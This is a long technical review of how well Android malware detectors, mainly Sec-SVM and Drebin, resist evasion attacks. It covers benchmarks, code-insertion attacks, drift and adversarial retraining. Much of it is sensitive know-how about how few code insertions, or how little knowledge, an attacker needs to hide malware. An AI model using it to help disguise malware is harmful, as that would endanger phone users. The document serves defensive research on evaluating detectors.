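To measure robustness, they converted each attacked app's loss ℓ to e^(−ℓ) and averaged the results over apps and budgets. A loss of 0 counts as 1, a loss of 1 as 0.37 and a loss of 3 as 0.05. They then calculated how closely evenness and robustness matched from app to app, separately for each classifier. The table gives rank correlations for ℰ₁ with Integrated Gradients, where 1 would mean that both measures put the apps in the same order:

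| Classifier | Drebin data, 2010–2012 | Newer data, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with a curved boundary (RBF kernel) | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |

All five correlations were lower on the newer apps, and those for the linear classifiers fell by about half. Melis and colleagues describe every result for these two explanation methods on the newer data as significant at the 1% level, but their table doesn't support this for ridge regression, where the correlations with ℰ₂ were only 0.07 to 0.10. The plain gradient was unreliable even for the curved SVM, with a Pearson correlation for ℰ₁ of 0.04 on the Drebin data and −0.78 on the newer data.

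The two example apps show that a more even explanation doesn't always mean an app is harder to hide. One belonged to FakeInstaller and the other to Plankton, another malware family. Sec-SVM's explanation was more even for the FakeInstaller app (ℰ₁ of 0.73, against 0.63 for the Plankton app), yet hiding the FakeInstaller app took fewer additions, 31 instead of 39. ℰ₁ and ℰ₂ can also give different results. For the Plankton app, ℰ₁ was almost the same for Sec-SVM and the curved SVM (0.63 and 0.61), but ℰ₂ was twice as high for Sec-SVM (0.53 and 0.26). Hiding this app took 39 additions against Sec-SVM and 31 against the curved SVM.

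The way a linear detector computes its score may explain why evenness is only loosely linked to robustness. When an attacker can only add features, the number needed to evade detection depends on the app's score and on the negative weights of features the app lacks. Evenness measures neither directly, since it concerns only the features already in the app. Apps with many features of similar weight probably tend to have high scores, which would produce a correlation. If so, the score itself should predict robustness at least as well and would be a useful baseline for future studies.

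Melis and colleagues also compared the classifiers with one another and found that those with more even explanations tended to lose less of their detection rate under attack. They compared only five types of classifier, so a single very even and very robust one, such as Sec-SVM, can account for much of that pattern. Linear detectors can be tested without relying on evenness, because computing the exact curve takes so little time. Evenness could still help narrow down a long list of nonlinear models before the best ones are tested with a simulated attack.

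### What even weights do to Drebin's explanations

With an ordinary SVM, the few features Drebin names in an explanation can make up much of the evidence. In the SecML tutorial's example of a malicious app, the five most relevant features accounted for 48% of the total relevance and the top ten for 67%. The two most relevant were a call that reads the name of the phone network and the permission to send text messages.

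Sec-SVM's explanation for the FakeInstaller app spread relevance much more evenly across features. The top ten features each had between 3.39% and 3.51% of the total relevance, and the top five made up about 17%. For the Plankton app, the leading features were tied at 0.93% each, so a list of five would cover less than 5% of the total, and a slightly different training run could produce a list with other features.

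A flat list can also make less informative features prominent. Six of the ten features in the FakeInstaller explanation were names of app components. These names may help an analyst recognise the family, but they reveal less about the app's behaviour than the permission to send text messages, which had almost the same relevance. When weights are uneven, training can rank such a permission far above the names, but that ranking disappears once their weights all reach the cap.

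A designer could make these explanations more useful by adding up the relevance of related features. An analyst would then see, for example, that SMS functions contributed 20% of the evidence, instead of seeing a selection from thirty tied strings. The designer could also order tied features by how much more often they occur in malware than in benign apps. Either change would affect only the display, so the detector would be just as hard to evade.

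### The 2025 benchmark

The Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark, ELSA-RAMD, tests detectors on newer apps. ELSA, an EU research project on secure and safe AI, labels an app as malicious if at least ten antivirus engines detect it and as benign if none does, and leaves out the rest. One of the benchmark's three tracks tests detectors against changes to the feature vector. It measures detection after 25, 50 and 100 changes and ranks entries by the result at 100.

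Sec-SVM is one of two official baselines in the organisers' code collection, *android detectors*, and the other is Drebin. The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition used this benchmark in 2025, with Demontis and Biggio among its organisers. DeepTrust, a detector built from neural networks, won the track. *DeepTrust* (October 2025) gives the competition results together with tests of several other models on the same 1,250 malicious apps:

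| Detector | False positives | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Network with mild adversarial training | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

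Bounding the weights clearly helped. After 25 changes, Drebin still caught 6 of the 966 malicious apps it had detected at first, while Sec-SVM caught 187 of 942. Sec-SVM also came second in the competition at all three budgets. But 80% of attacks on Sec-SVM succeeded after 25 changes, so it offers poor protection if an attacker can make that many in practice. For comparison, the median app in Herzog and colleagues' data contains 199 strings.

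The benchmark's smallest budget is too large to show where a cap on the weights makes the most difference. In 2017, the gap between the SVM and Sec-SVM emerged at two to fifteen changes, a range the benchmark does not measure. A designer who expects attackers to make only a few changes should add budgets such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15.

DeepTrust kept far more of its detection ability, with an attack success rate of 45% after 25 changes. It uses two networks that have had adversarial training, meaning they learned from artificially modified apps as well as real ones. It labels an app malicious if the first, more heavily trained network scores it at least 0.78 or the second scores it at least 0.5. Otherwise, an anomaly detector determines whether to accept the second network's benign verdict or use the first network's score with a lower cut-off of 0.5. An attacker therefore has to evade both networks,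 which have learned to represent apps differently.

Some of DeepTrust's lead over Sec-SVM may come from where DeepTrust's cut-off was set. DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms on the 5,000 benign apps, compared with 22 for Sec-SVM. Lowering Sec-SVM's cut-off until it also raised 49 would help it detect more malware before and after an attack, but probably not enough to close a gap of 28 percentage points.

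ELSA's rules describe an attacker who knows the features and the model and has unrestricted access to it. According to *DeepTrust*, however, the simulated attack uses only the scores that the detector returns. The attack is a genetic algorithm. It starts with sets of changes based on features of benign apps, keeps the sets that lower the score most, and recombines and varies them for a fixed number of rounds. It can add any feature but remove only certain types.

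The genetic algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, and it may work better against some detectors than others. DeepTrust is designed to make the search harder, because an attacker who sees only the final score can't tell which network produced it. An attacker with perfect knowledge could examine each network separately and might need far fewer changes. The ordinary neural network had no defence, yet it did about as well as Sec-SVM. It may really have been that robust, or the genetic algorithm may have been worse at finding the changes that would fool it.

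For Drebin and Sec-SVM, a tester can find the exact worst-case detection rate by sorting the weights. The organisers provide both detectors with trained weights, so anyone can do this for every budget from 1 to 100 changes by applying the benchmark's rules on permitted changes. The genetic algorithm reduced Sec-SVM's detection rate to 15.0% at 25 changes, so the true worst-case rate at that budget is at most 15.0% and may be much lower.

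## Testing with modified apps that still work

A test that edits feature vectors can make a detector look weaker than it is by allowing vectors that no working app could have. It can also make the detector look stronger than it is by counting 50 changed features as 50 separate edits when a few edits to the app would change them all. Pierazzi and colleagues tested Sec-SVM with real modified apps, and their results suggest that the second error is more serious.

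### Why an edited vector may not match any app

An extractor turns any app into a vector, but no general method turns a vector back into an app, partly because the strings depend on each other. Drebin works out the permissions in set S6 from the calls in S5, so no app can produce a vector that contains a restricted call but not the permission it uses. Other vectors match only broken apps. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deleting a sensor from a malicious app, which only changes a 1 to a 0 in the vector but may stop the malware from working.

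Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a problem-space attack, meaning one that changes the app itself:

| Condition | What it requires | In their Android test |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker uses only changes that can be made to a real app | Adding code, never removing any |
| Preserved behaviour | The modified app does what the original did | The additions do nothing when the app runs |
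| Plausibility | The modified app resembles a real one | Limits on new permissions, and a check that each app installs and starts |
| Survival of preprocessing | Routine clean-up, such as removing redundant code, does not undo the change | A standard program optimiser left the additions in place |

Pierazzi and colleagues checked each app by starting it in an emulator. This basic check shows that the app isn't broken outright, but not that every malicious function still works. For that, they rely on the design of the attack, which leaves the malware's own code alone. The preprocessing result also weakens the case for one possible defence, an extractor that skips code it can recognise as unreachable, because it would probably have recorded these additions anyway.

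Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same restrictions. So if an exact test on vectors allows everything a real attacker could do and finds no way to evade the detector, no modified app can evade it either. But an evasive vector guarantees an evasive app only if the attacker can set every feature independently, which is roughly true of the pixels in an image but not of the strings in an app.

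### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to change the vector x by δ. The modified app z′ usually has the vector

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where φ is the extractor and η contains the side-effect features. These change only because the app has to meet the four conditions. An added API call, for example, needs valid inputs and other code that it depends on, and these can bring in strings of their own.

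Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the attacker adds a feature with a weight of −0.5. If this also adds strings with weights of −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the score falls by 0.9 in total. The score rises by 0.2 if the extra strings instead have weights of 0.4 and 0.3.

The effect also depends on the app that receives the code, because each string counts only once. If the malware already contained the strings with weights 0.4 and 0.3, the same addition would lower its score by the full 0.5. Malware tends to contain many strings with positive weights, so the added strings that would raise its score may often be there already and have no effect. An attacker with perfect knowledge can also calculate the total effect of each addition and discard those that raise the score.

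The extra features that come with an added feature matter more when weights are even. In an ordinary SVM, one large negative weight can outweigh all of them. Sec-SVM gives the wanted feature little more weight than each extra one, so the result depends on how many of the extra features raise the score and how many lower it.

### Results for the SVM and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues ran the experiment on the roughly 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 that they had used to train both detectors, with Sec-SVM's weights capped at 0.25. They simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge who added code from benign apps to malware. Each addition could introduce at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

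They attacked only malware that the detector had caught before it was modified, and they used two confidence levels. The low-confidence attack stopped as soon as the score fell below zero. The high-confidence attack continued until at least a quarter of the benign apps scored as high as the modified malware or higher. An operator who lowered the cut-off enough to catch these apps would therefore also flag at least a quarter of benign apps.

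Every app that the software managed to rebuild evaded detection. The attack success rate was therefore 100% for both detectors at both confidence levels.

Evading Sec-SVM did require adding more features, more than 50 on average. This roughly doubled the number in a typical app, since *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments* (Pendlebury, 2021) reports an average of 50 features per app in later tests on much the same data. The number of added features varies widely, and Pendlebury, who co-led the original study, plots it on a scale that runs to 200.

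The apps themselves changed much less. Pierazzi and colleagues compared the modified malware with benign apps on nine statistics: file size, code complexity, and the numbers of permissions, API calls, web addresses, activities, services and receivers, intents, and content providers. Modifying apps to evade Sec-SVM tended to increase all nine, but the vast majority of modified apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. The statistics differed little between apps modified to evade the SVM and those modified to evade Sec-SVM.

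This check is lenient, and Pierazzi and colleagues describe it as only qualitative. The range is so wide that it excludes only the most extreme benign apps, and an app can look normal on each statistic while having a very unusual combination of them. Still, dozens of added features left few obvious traces, which weakens an assumption behind the 2017 tests. Demontis and colleagues studied attackers who make a limited number of changes because they reasoned that modified malware should show few traces of manipulation.

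The attack was also fast. Deciding what to add took almost no time, and rewriting an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000 (about 33 minutes). At 100 seconds each, one machine could modify 1,000 apps in 28 hours. The experiment used a large machine, with 48 virtual processors and 290 GB of memory, but anyone can rent a similar one.

### Counting insertions instead of features

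The cap loses much of its force because it limits the effect of each feature, while the attacker adds features in groups. Suppose one insertion of code adds up to g visible features, meaning features that are in the vocabulary and not already in the app. If no weight is below −B, each insertion can lower the score by at most gB. Putting gB in place of B in the formula for single changes gives the guaranteed minimum number of insertions:

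$$j_{\min} = \left\lfloor \frac{f(x)}{gB} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With a cap of 0.5 and g = 10, one insertion could lower the score by as much as 5, so a single insertion can be enough to hide an app that scores 2. The table shows the guaranteed minimum for such an app:

| Cap B | 1 feature per insertion | 10 features | 19 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
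| 0.05 | 41 | 5 | 3 |

If each insertion adds ten features, the cap must be ten times tighter to restore the original guarantee of five. If such a tight cap also applies to positive weights, few apps could score 2. With a bias of −0.5 and a cap of 0.05, an app would need at least 50 positively weighted features to reach that score, and the median app in Herzog and colleagues' data has only about 56 vocabulary features in total.

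If an attacker only adds code, however, B in this formula can be the lower bound alone. Tightening only that bound would make additions less effective without reducing what suspicious features contribute to the score, but it could cause more false alarms. Pierazzi and colleagues limited the size of both positive and negative weights to 0.25. Their attack exploited the negative weights, for which this limit is looser than the −0.1 suggested by the 2017 results. If an app scores 2 and each insertion adds ten features, the guaranteed minimum is three insertions with a lower bound of −0.1 but only one with −0.25. Their Sec-SVM may therefore have been easier to evade by adding code than the original. A tighter lower bound would probably have increased the number of insertions required, but the formula gives no reason to think it would have stopped an automated attack.

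The 19-feature column comes from another experiment by Pendlebury, who looked for insertions that work on many malicious apps at once. The most effective insertions, which each hid at least 90% of the malware, added a median of 19 features. The best single insertion hid 4,413 of the 4,503 malicious apps that an ordinary SVM had detected (98%), and two insertions hid all of them.

Pendlebury didn't run this experiment on Sec-SVM, and the 98% probably wouldn't carry over. The same activity name appeared in all but two of the most effective insertions, so a large negative weight on that one string may explain much of the attack's success. A cap on weights would prevent one string from having so much influence. If the 50 or so features needed against Sec-SVM came in groups of about 19, the attacker would need roughly three insertions instead of one or two. This estimate is rough because it combines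 two experiments.

The formula gives a worst case. An insertion lowers the score by the full gB only if all g features are new to the app and have the lowest weight allowed, and most insertions will contain a mixture. A tester with a catalogue of possible insertions can get a better guarantee for a particular app:

1. For each insertion, add up the negative weights of the features that the app lacks, and ignore the positive ones.
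2. Sort the insertions by the size of these totals, largest first.
3. Count how many it takes for the combined total to exceed the app's score.

No attacker limited to that catalogue can succeed with fewer insertions. The true minimum may be higher, because insertions overlap and a feature that appears in two of them counts only once. Sorting gives the exact minimum for single features, but not when insertions overlap. Finding the smallest set of insertions then becomes a covering problem, which can take far too long to solve exactly when the catalogue is large. The tester can still establish that the minimum lies between the lower bound above and the number of insertions in the best attack that a search finds.

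The theory behind the cap also suggests a different constraint when one insertion adds several features. If an attacker can make only a limited number of insertions, the designer needs to limit the total weight each insertion can add. A cap on individual weights does this only loosely. For example, twenty features that nearly always occur together can each stay within a bound of −0.1 and still lower the score by 2.

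Grouping also makes the large budgets in feature-vector tests more realistic. Five insertions of 19 features each would total 95, close to the ELSA benchmark's largest budget of 100 changed features, though that budget may look extreme next to a typical app. Sec-SVM's 5.4% detection rate at that budget may be more relevant to an automated attacker than its much better results after a few changes.

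### Objections to the result

The 100% success rate leaves out every app that the software failed to rebuild. The appendix to Pierazzi and colleagues' paper gives the share of apps rebuilt without errors. The last column below treats every failed rebuild as malware that the detector still catches, as a percentage of all 5,952 malicious test apps:

| Detector and attack | Detected before the attack | Rebuilt without errors | Detection rate if failures count as caught |
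|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 9.4% |
| SVM, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 13.4% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 13.5% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 18.4% |

Even on this count, which favours the detectors as much as possible, Sec-SVM detects only four or five percentage points more malware than the SVM after the attack, compared with 20 points less before it.

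Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, such as one that affects large apps built for older versions of Android. That seems plausible, and a determined attacker could fix the bugs or use other software. But the failures were almost twice as common for Sec-SVM as for the SVM, probably because each extra insertion can cause a failure. If the apps that needed the most additions also failed most often, the published numbers of added features understate the work needed to evade Sec-SVM.

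A more serious limitation is that the attack assumes perfect knowledge of the detector. Berger and colleagues left it out of their experiments because most simple attackers have no access to a detector's training data or learning algorithm. The result therefore shows only what a well-informed attacker can do.

The random split matters less. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that it makes the attack harder, because a detector is likely to be most confident about apps that resemble its training data. Newer malware would often start with a lower score and need fewer additions. They used only one split because running all the configurations took about a month. However, all of the roughly 3,300 rebuilt apps evaded Sec-SVM in the low-confidence attack, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

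Another defence of Sec-SVM is that Demontis and colleagues claimed only to mitigate the impact of attacks, not to prevent evasion, and Sec-SVM did force the attacker to add more features. The disagreement is about how much effort those extra features take. Making 50 changes instead of a few could deter someone who edits each app by hand, but it adds almost no work for an attacker with a program that makes all the changes in a couple of minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness, and their evidence supports this for attackers who have such a program.

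Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, used about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again found that attacks can evade both a leading Android detector and its hardened version, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also replaced the condition about preprocessing with one called "absent artifacts", which requires that the attack leave no telltale traces.

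### Training on modified apps

If testing on vectors gives misleading results, training on edited vectors may prepare a detector for the wrong attack. Berger and colleagues tested this with Drebin and two other detectors. They repeatedly attacked each detector, added the modified malware to its training data and retrained it, using edited vectors for one version and apps that had really been changed for the other. When they attacked both versions with modified apps, the two differed by up to 96%. Training on edited vectors helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered detection.

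Pendlebury compared the same two approaches using insertions chosen to work on many apps at once. After each round of training, the simulated attacker searched again for the best insertions against the new detector:

| Detector | Detection at 1% false positives, no attack | Attack success, 1 insertion | 4 insertions | 10 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (Drebin) | 85.5% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
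| Linear, trained on real insertions | 76.1% | 17.4% | 35.1% | 82.6% |
| Neural network | 90.0% | 78.8% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Network, trained on edited vectors | 87.7% | 18.4% | 38.0% | 66.6% |
| Network, trained on real insertions | 87.2% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 20.4% |

The two trained networks detect almost the same share of unmodified malware, but ten insertions are more than three times as likely to defeat the one that learned from edited vectors. (The table shows the version with the most training on real insertions for each type of detector, and the better of two networks trained on a mixture of edited and unmodified malware.)

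The linear detector gained much less from this training than the neural network, and its ordinary detection rate fell by more than nine points. Pendlebury had expected this, because a linear detector has only one weight per feature and cannot learn that a feature means something different when it appears with others. Sec-SVM has the same limitation despite its bounded weights, so it would probably also gain less than a neural network, though Pendlebury didn't test this.

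The network's results are also limited because the attacker in this test chose from the same catalogue of 1,395 insertions that Pendlebury used for training. The table shows that a detector can learn to resist known kinds of insertions, but an attacker who collects new ones from other benign apps might do considerably better.

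## Testing over time and against attackers who know less

Most attackers never see a detector's weights, and most operators retrain their detectors as apps change. A cap on the weights might therefore protect better in practice than it does against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Three papers from 2026 tested Sec-SVM under more realistic conditions. In the main one, *More Is Never Less*, Herzog and colleagues ran Drebin and Sec-SVM on three years of new apps and simulated five attackers, whose knowledge of the detector ranged from none to complete.

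### Three years of new apps

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, and about one in ten met this threshold. Each detector was trained on the 2021 apps and then updated every month from January 2022 through active learning. It scored the new apps, a simulated analyst labelled the 400 with the least certain scores (about 9% of an average month's apps), and the detector retrained using those labels. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

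Without an attack, Drebin's F1 was 30.5% and Sec-SVM's was 26.9%. Both are low mainly because of drift. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured drift in the same collection without retraining. Their detectors trained on half of the 2021 apps and missed 36% of the malware in the other half. They then missed 64% of the malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024. (These are averages over seven types of detector and three sets of features.)

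With Drebin's features, the ordinary SVM had an F1 of 81.7% in the first month after the training period, and Sec-SVM had 78.7%. Over three years, their averages were 25.8% and 24.7%. The cap thus lowered F1 by three points in the first month and by about one point on average over the whole period, while drift lowered it by more than 50.

The cap may not explain all of the 3.6-point gap in F1 between Drebin and Sec-SVM in Herzog and colleagues' test. They used bounds of ±0.5 with C = 1, and also tried caps from 0.125 to 8 on the validation months, where no setting raised F1 by more than 0.1 percentage points. A cap of 8 probably restricts nothing, so removing the cap would hardly have helped Sec-SVM in those months. The rest of the gap could come from the different training programs, or the cap may have mattered more after the validation months. The comparison gives only F1, so the two detectors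 may have had different false positive rates.

Active learning depends on a detector being less confident about the apps it gets wrong. The weight cap did not weaken this link between confidence and correctness, as both detectors scored 5.2 on E-AURC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Five attackers with 100 insertions

All five attackers can add up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps to each malware app. They choose from 33,280 fragments that earlier researchers had extracted, of which only 3,143 make distinct changes to the 10,000 features that Drebin and Sec-SVM use. Herzog and colleagues knew which features each fragment adds, so they changed the apps' feature vectors directly instead of rebuilding the apps. Their results therefore assume that an app would still work with as many as 100 added fragments.

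Each month, the attackers targeted the malware that the current detector had caught. The modified apps did not enter retraining. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the test months:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Nothing about the detector | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| Informed random | The features | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| AdvDroidZero | The features and the detector's scores | 78.4% | 72.9% |
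| EvadeDroid | The features and the detector's scores | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the weights | 100% | 100% |

(Bostani and Moonsamy devised EvadeDroid, and He and colleagues devised AdvDroidZero. Herzog and colleagues rebuilt both to use the shared fragments.)

Keeping the weights secret gave almost no protection at this budget. An attacker who knew only which features the detector uses, and picked useful fragments at random, hid nearly all the malware. Even the attacker who knew nothing hid two-thirds of it.

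Sec-SVM did better than Drebin only against AdvDroidZero, which succeeded less often than an attacker who knew the features and chose at random. AdvDroidZero's search seems to work poorly when there are many fragments to choose from. When McFadden and colleagues gave it their full collection instead of a selection of 662 changes, its average success rate fell from 51.8% to 34.7%.

For all five attackers, the attack success rate against Sec-SVM was also above the average for the thirteen detectors that could be evaded. RAMDA, a neural detector also designed to resist evasion, did much better. Blind random insertions hid 12.2% of the malware it had caught, and an attacker with perfect knowledge hid 64.4%. Its F1 without an attack was 36.3%, nearly ten points above Sec-SVM's. RAMDA also flags apps that its network cannot reconstruct accurately, which may help because adding a lot of foreign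 code makes an app unusual.

### Why a large budget hides the effect of the cap

Demontis and colleagues designed the cap to make attackers change more features, but an attack success rate after 100 insertions hardly measures whether it does. If every attack evaded Drebin after one insertion and Sec-SVM after thirty, the success rate would be 100% for both. Herzog and colleagues call their budget a stress test and do not report how many insertions each evasion took. The simulated attackers add fragments one at a time, so the same runs could have been used to calculate success rates after 1, 5, 10 or 25 insertions.

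A cap limits how much any one feature can lower the score, but the effect of a random attack that adds many features depends on the average reduction per feature, which a cap may leave unchanged. Consider two invented detectors and a malicious app that lacks 20 of their features. The first detector has a weight of −2.5 on one of these features and 0 on the other 19, while the second has a weight of −0.125 on all 20. In both cases, a random addition lowers the score by 0.125 on average.

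Suppose the app scores 1.0. Three different random additions hide it from the first detector 15% of the time, because they have to include the one strong feature, and never hide it from the second. Ten additions hide it from the first detector half of the time and from the second every time. Even weights thus help against a few random additions and can do harm against many. This may be why the informed random attacker did slightly better against Sec-SVM than against Drebin. (The difference for the blind attacker is too small to interpret, since Sec-SVM's result varied by about three points between runs.)

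### Attacks with twenty queries

McFadden and colleagues gave attackers a much smaller budget of 20 queries per app, and each query revealed only whether the detector classified the app as malicious or benign. The attackers also had a substitute detector of the same type, trained on different apps, to guide them. Sec-SVM again had bounds of ±0.5 and C = 1, and the fragments came from the same collection. The target malware was from the year after training, and all seven types of detector had caught it before the attack.

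| Attack | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| The 2020 attack, using the substitute's weights | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% |

The weight cap lowered the success rates of the three weaker attacks by 10 to 20 percentage points. The pattern was the same when McFadden and colleagues raised the threshold for labelling an app as malware from two scanners to four. At that threshold, AdvDroidZero succeeded with 88.2% of apps against the SVM and 71.4% against Sec-SVM.

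These results are compatible with those after 100 insertions. EvadeDroid uses one query per fragment it tries, so 20 queries allow at most 20 insertions. The random attacker chooses at random whether to insert or to query, so it makes about two insertions per query, or about 40 in all. Sec-SVM's advantage over the SVM against EvadeDroid was 10.5 points with up to 20 insertions and zero with up to 100. Against the random attacker, it was 20 points with about 40 insertions and had disappeared by 100.

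The difference probably has other causes besides the budget. McFadden and colleagues averaged their results over three feature sets, did not retrain the detectors each month, and gave EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero the substitute's scores instead of the target's. The two studies are also not independent, because *More Is Never Less* shares all three of its authors with *REPLICANT*.

The weight cap gave almost no protection against the two strongest attacks. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error on the substitute, and never sees the target's scores or weights. Pierazzi and colleagues' 2020 attack used the substitute's weights and did just as well. A substitute trained on other apps from the same store and year is evidently close enough to the real Sec-SVM for these attacks to work. This fits Demontis and colleagues' point that keeping a classifier secret matters less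 when its weights are even, although the substitute worked equally well against the ordinary SVM.

Drift also makes evasion easier. Averaged over all the detectors and settings, the random attacker hid 46% of the detected malware that dated from the same year as the training apps, 59% from one year later, 77% from two years later and 88% from three years later. This is probably because newer malware scores closer to the cut-off, which capping the weights cannot compensate for.

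### Counting the changes

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) report how many features each evasion changed. They trained Drebin and Sec-SVM on apps from 2014 to 2017, using 10,000 features, and attacked 100 malicious apps from 2018 that the detectors had caught. Their attacker had perfect knowledge and could add or conceal up to 50 individual features.

The attack always succeeded, changing an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. For Drebin, a single change was therefore enough for nearly all of the apps. As the theory predicts, the cap on weights made evasion take about six times as many changes, but six changes are still very few for an automated attack.

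Sec-SVM's advantage over Drebin nearly disappeared when Scano and colleagues used the 2020 attack, which inserts whole blocks of code. The attack changed an average of 20.7 features for Drebin and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, only 1.3 times as many. Only 5.0 and 13.3 of these changes were expected, and the rest were side effects. Changing one well-chosen feature would have been enough against Drebin.

Scano and colleagues also checked more thoroughly than earlier researchers whether the modified malware still worked. They ran each app on a real phone before and after modification, checked the logs for crashes and compared its API calls. For their own attack, 46 of 50 apps passed. The 2020 software at first built only 4 of 100 apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM. After Scano and colleagues repaired it, every app evaded detection, but only 32 of 50 passed the comparison (38 according to the paper's text).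 Success rates that count every evasive app, or that assume all insertions are harmless, therefore probably overstate how much working malware gets through.

In a second test, the attacker saw only the detector's scores. With at most ten queries, DroidBreaker hid 94% of the malware from Drebin and 96% from Sec-SVM. On the ELSA benchmark's newer apps, it hid 95% from each. However, the attacker could make up to 300 changes before using a single query, and the average modified app had more than 300 altered components. A query limit is a poor guide to how many features an attacker changes, so an evaluation of a weight cap needs to report both.

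The same distinction helps explain why the three studies disagree about AdvDroidZero:

| Test | Budget | Drebin or ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues | 20 queries | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| Herzog and colleagues | 100 insertions | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Scano and colleagues, apps from 2018 | 40 queries | 84% | 89% |
| Scano and colleagues, apps from 2020–2022 | 40 queries | 31% | 33% |

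Only Scano and colleagues ran the original AdvDroidZero software. It altered an average of 3,817 components per app in the 2018 data and 9,317 in the newer data, so capping each feature's weight was unlikely to make a difference. With 100 apps per test, the small differences in favour of Drebin could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the cap helped. Only 28 of the 50 modified apps tested still behaved as before, so many would have been useless to an attacker. Allowing for this, Scano and colleagues estimate AdvDroidZero's real success rate on the 2018 apps at 48% against Drebin and 51% against Sec-SVM.

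### When attacked malware enters retraining

An operator who retrains the detector every month may eventually label some of the modified malware and train on it. Herzog and colleagues tested this by having an attacker with perfect knowledge modify every malicious app from January 2022 onwards. The modified apps replaced the originals in the monthly cycle, and the analyst correctly labelled as malware any that the detector selected.

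In one version, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign. Such an app scores just below the cut-off, where the classification is uncertain, so the detector is likely to send it to the analyst. In the other version, the attacker continued until the score was far enough below the cut-off that the detector would probably not select the app.

| Modified apps in retraining | Drebin, attack success | Drebin, F1 | Sec-SVM, attack success | Sec-SVM, F1 |
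|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Yes, attacker stops at the cut-off | 100% | 0% | 85.8% | 5.5% |
| Yes, attacker also avoids selection | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 3.4% |

Retraining on the modified apps helped Sec-SVM somewhat but did not usefully improve Drebin. One possible reason is that an attacker can hide an app from Drebin by adding only a few strongly weighted features, then switch to other features once retraining has corrected those weights. An attacker has to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, so retraining on each labelled app corrects more weights.

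However, Sec-SVM still did worse under attack than a program that flags every app. About 9.5% of the test apps were malware, so such a program would have an F1 of about 17%, three times Sec-SVM's best result under attack. The attack success rate overstates the improvement because it excludes malware that the detector missed even before modification. For example, if a detector catches 200 of 1,000 malicious apps before modification and 28 afterwards, the attack success rate is 86%, but the detector misses 97% of the malware. Even with no false alarms, its F1 would be about 5.4%.

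Some neural detectors learned far more from the same number of labels. Attack success against DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network that uses Drebin's features, fell to 55.4% in the first version and 49.5% in the second, with an F1 of about 17.5% in both. Attack success against DRMD, a network trained by reinforcement learning, fell to 26.0% and 20.7%, and F1 stayed above 32%.

### Adding modified malware on purpose

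Operators can create attack examples themselves instead of waiting for attackers to supply them. McFadden and colleagues attacked their own detectors over 15 rounds, each time adding the modified apps that evaded detection to the training data. They ran this process separately with the 2020 attack and with REPLICANT, then tested the retrained detectors against new attacks of both kinds. These attackers had full access to the detector.

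| Detector | Modified apps in training | Success of the 2020 attack | Success of REPLICANT | F1, first month | F1, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | From the 2020 attack | 100% | 99.9% | 80.7% | 25.7% |
| Sec-SVM | From the 2020 attack | 49.3% | 48.4% | 68.3% | 28.9% |
| SVM | From REPLICANT | 10.1% | 9.8% | 73.7% | 25.0% |
| Sec-SVM | From REPLICANT | 9.3% | 8.9% | 60.8% | 32.2% |

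The weight cap helped when the training examples came from the 2020 attack, which tends to reuse the same fragments. Training on these examples did not help the ordinary SVM but halved the attacks' success against Sec-SVM. REPLICANT produced more varied examples, and the cap made little difference when the detectors were trained on those. Both detectors then resisted about 90% of attacks, but Sec-SVM's F1 in the first month was 13 points lower than the SVM's.

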